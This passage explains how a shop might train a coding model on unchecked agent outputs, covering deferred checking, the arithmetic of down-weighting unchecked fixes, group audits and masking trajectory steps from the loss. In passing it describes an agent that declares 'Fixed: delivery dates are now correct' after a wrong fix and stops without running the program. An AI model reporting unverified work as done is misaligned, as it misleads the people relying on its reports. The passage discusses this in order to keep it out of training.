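Keeping outputs apart makes sense when it will become clear later whether they are correct. The February fix, for example, will get a real test the following February, and the shop can store it until then with a record of where it came from. The bug reports are useful immediately because a better model can attempt them again.

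Giving all unchecked data less weight reduces the influence of correct examples as well as wrong ones. Suppose the shop trains on 400 correct, checked fixes and 100,000 unchecked ones, of which 22% are wrong. At equal weight, wrong fixes make up 21.9% of the total. If each unchecked fix counts a hundredth as much as a checked one, wrong fixes still make up 15.7% of the total weight. At a thousandth, their share falls to 4.4%, but the 100,000 unchecked fixes together count only as much as 100 checked ones.

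Lower weight also doesn't correct a systematic error that the checked data don't cover. If none of the 400 checked fixes involves leap years, the model still trains only on the wrong rule for them. The shop would do better to audit each group separately, giving full weight to groups that pass and none to groups where the audit finds a repeated mistake.

The shop can leave parts of a trajectory out of the training loss in order to use it only for format and skills. The model could learn from the steps that find the right file and call the tools correctly, but not from the edit or the closing message "Fixed: delivery dates are now correct". This makes the model less likely to learn a wrong date rule. It may still learn bad working habits, such as stopping without running the program, because these habits are part of how the agent works.
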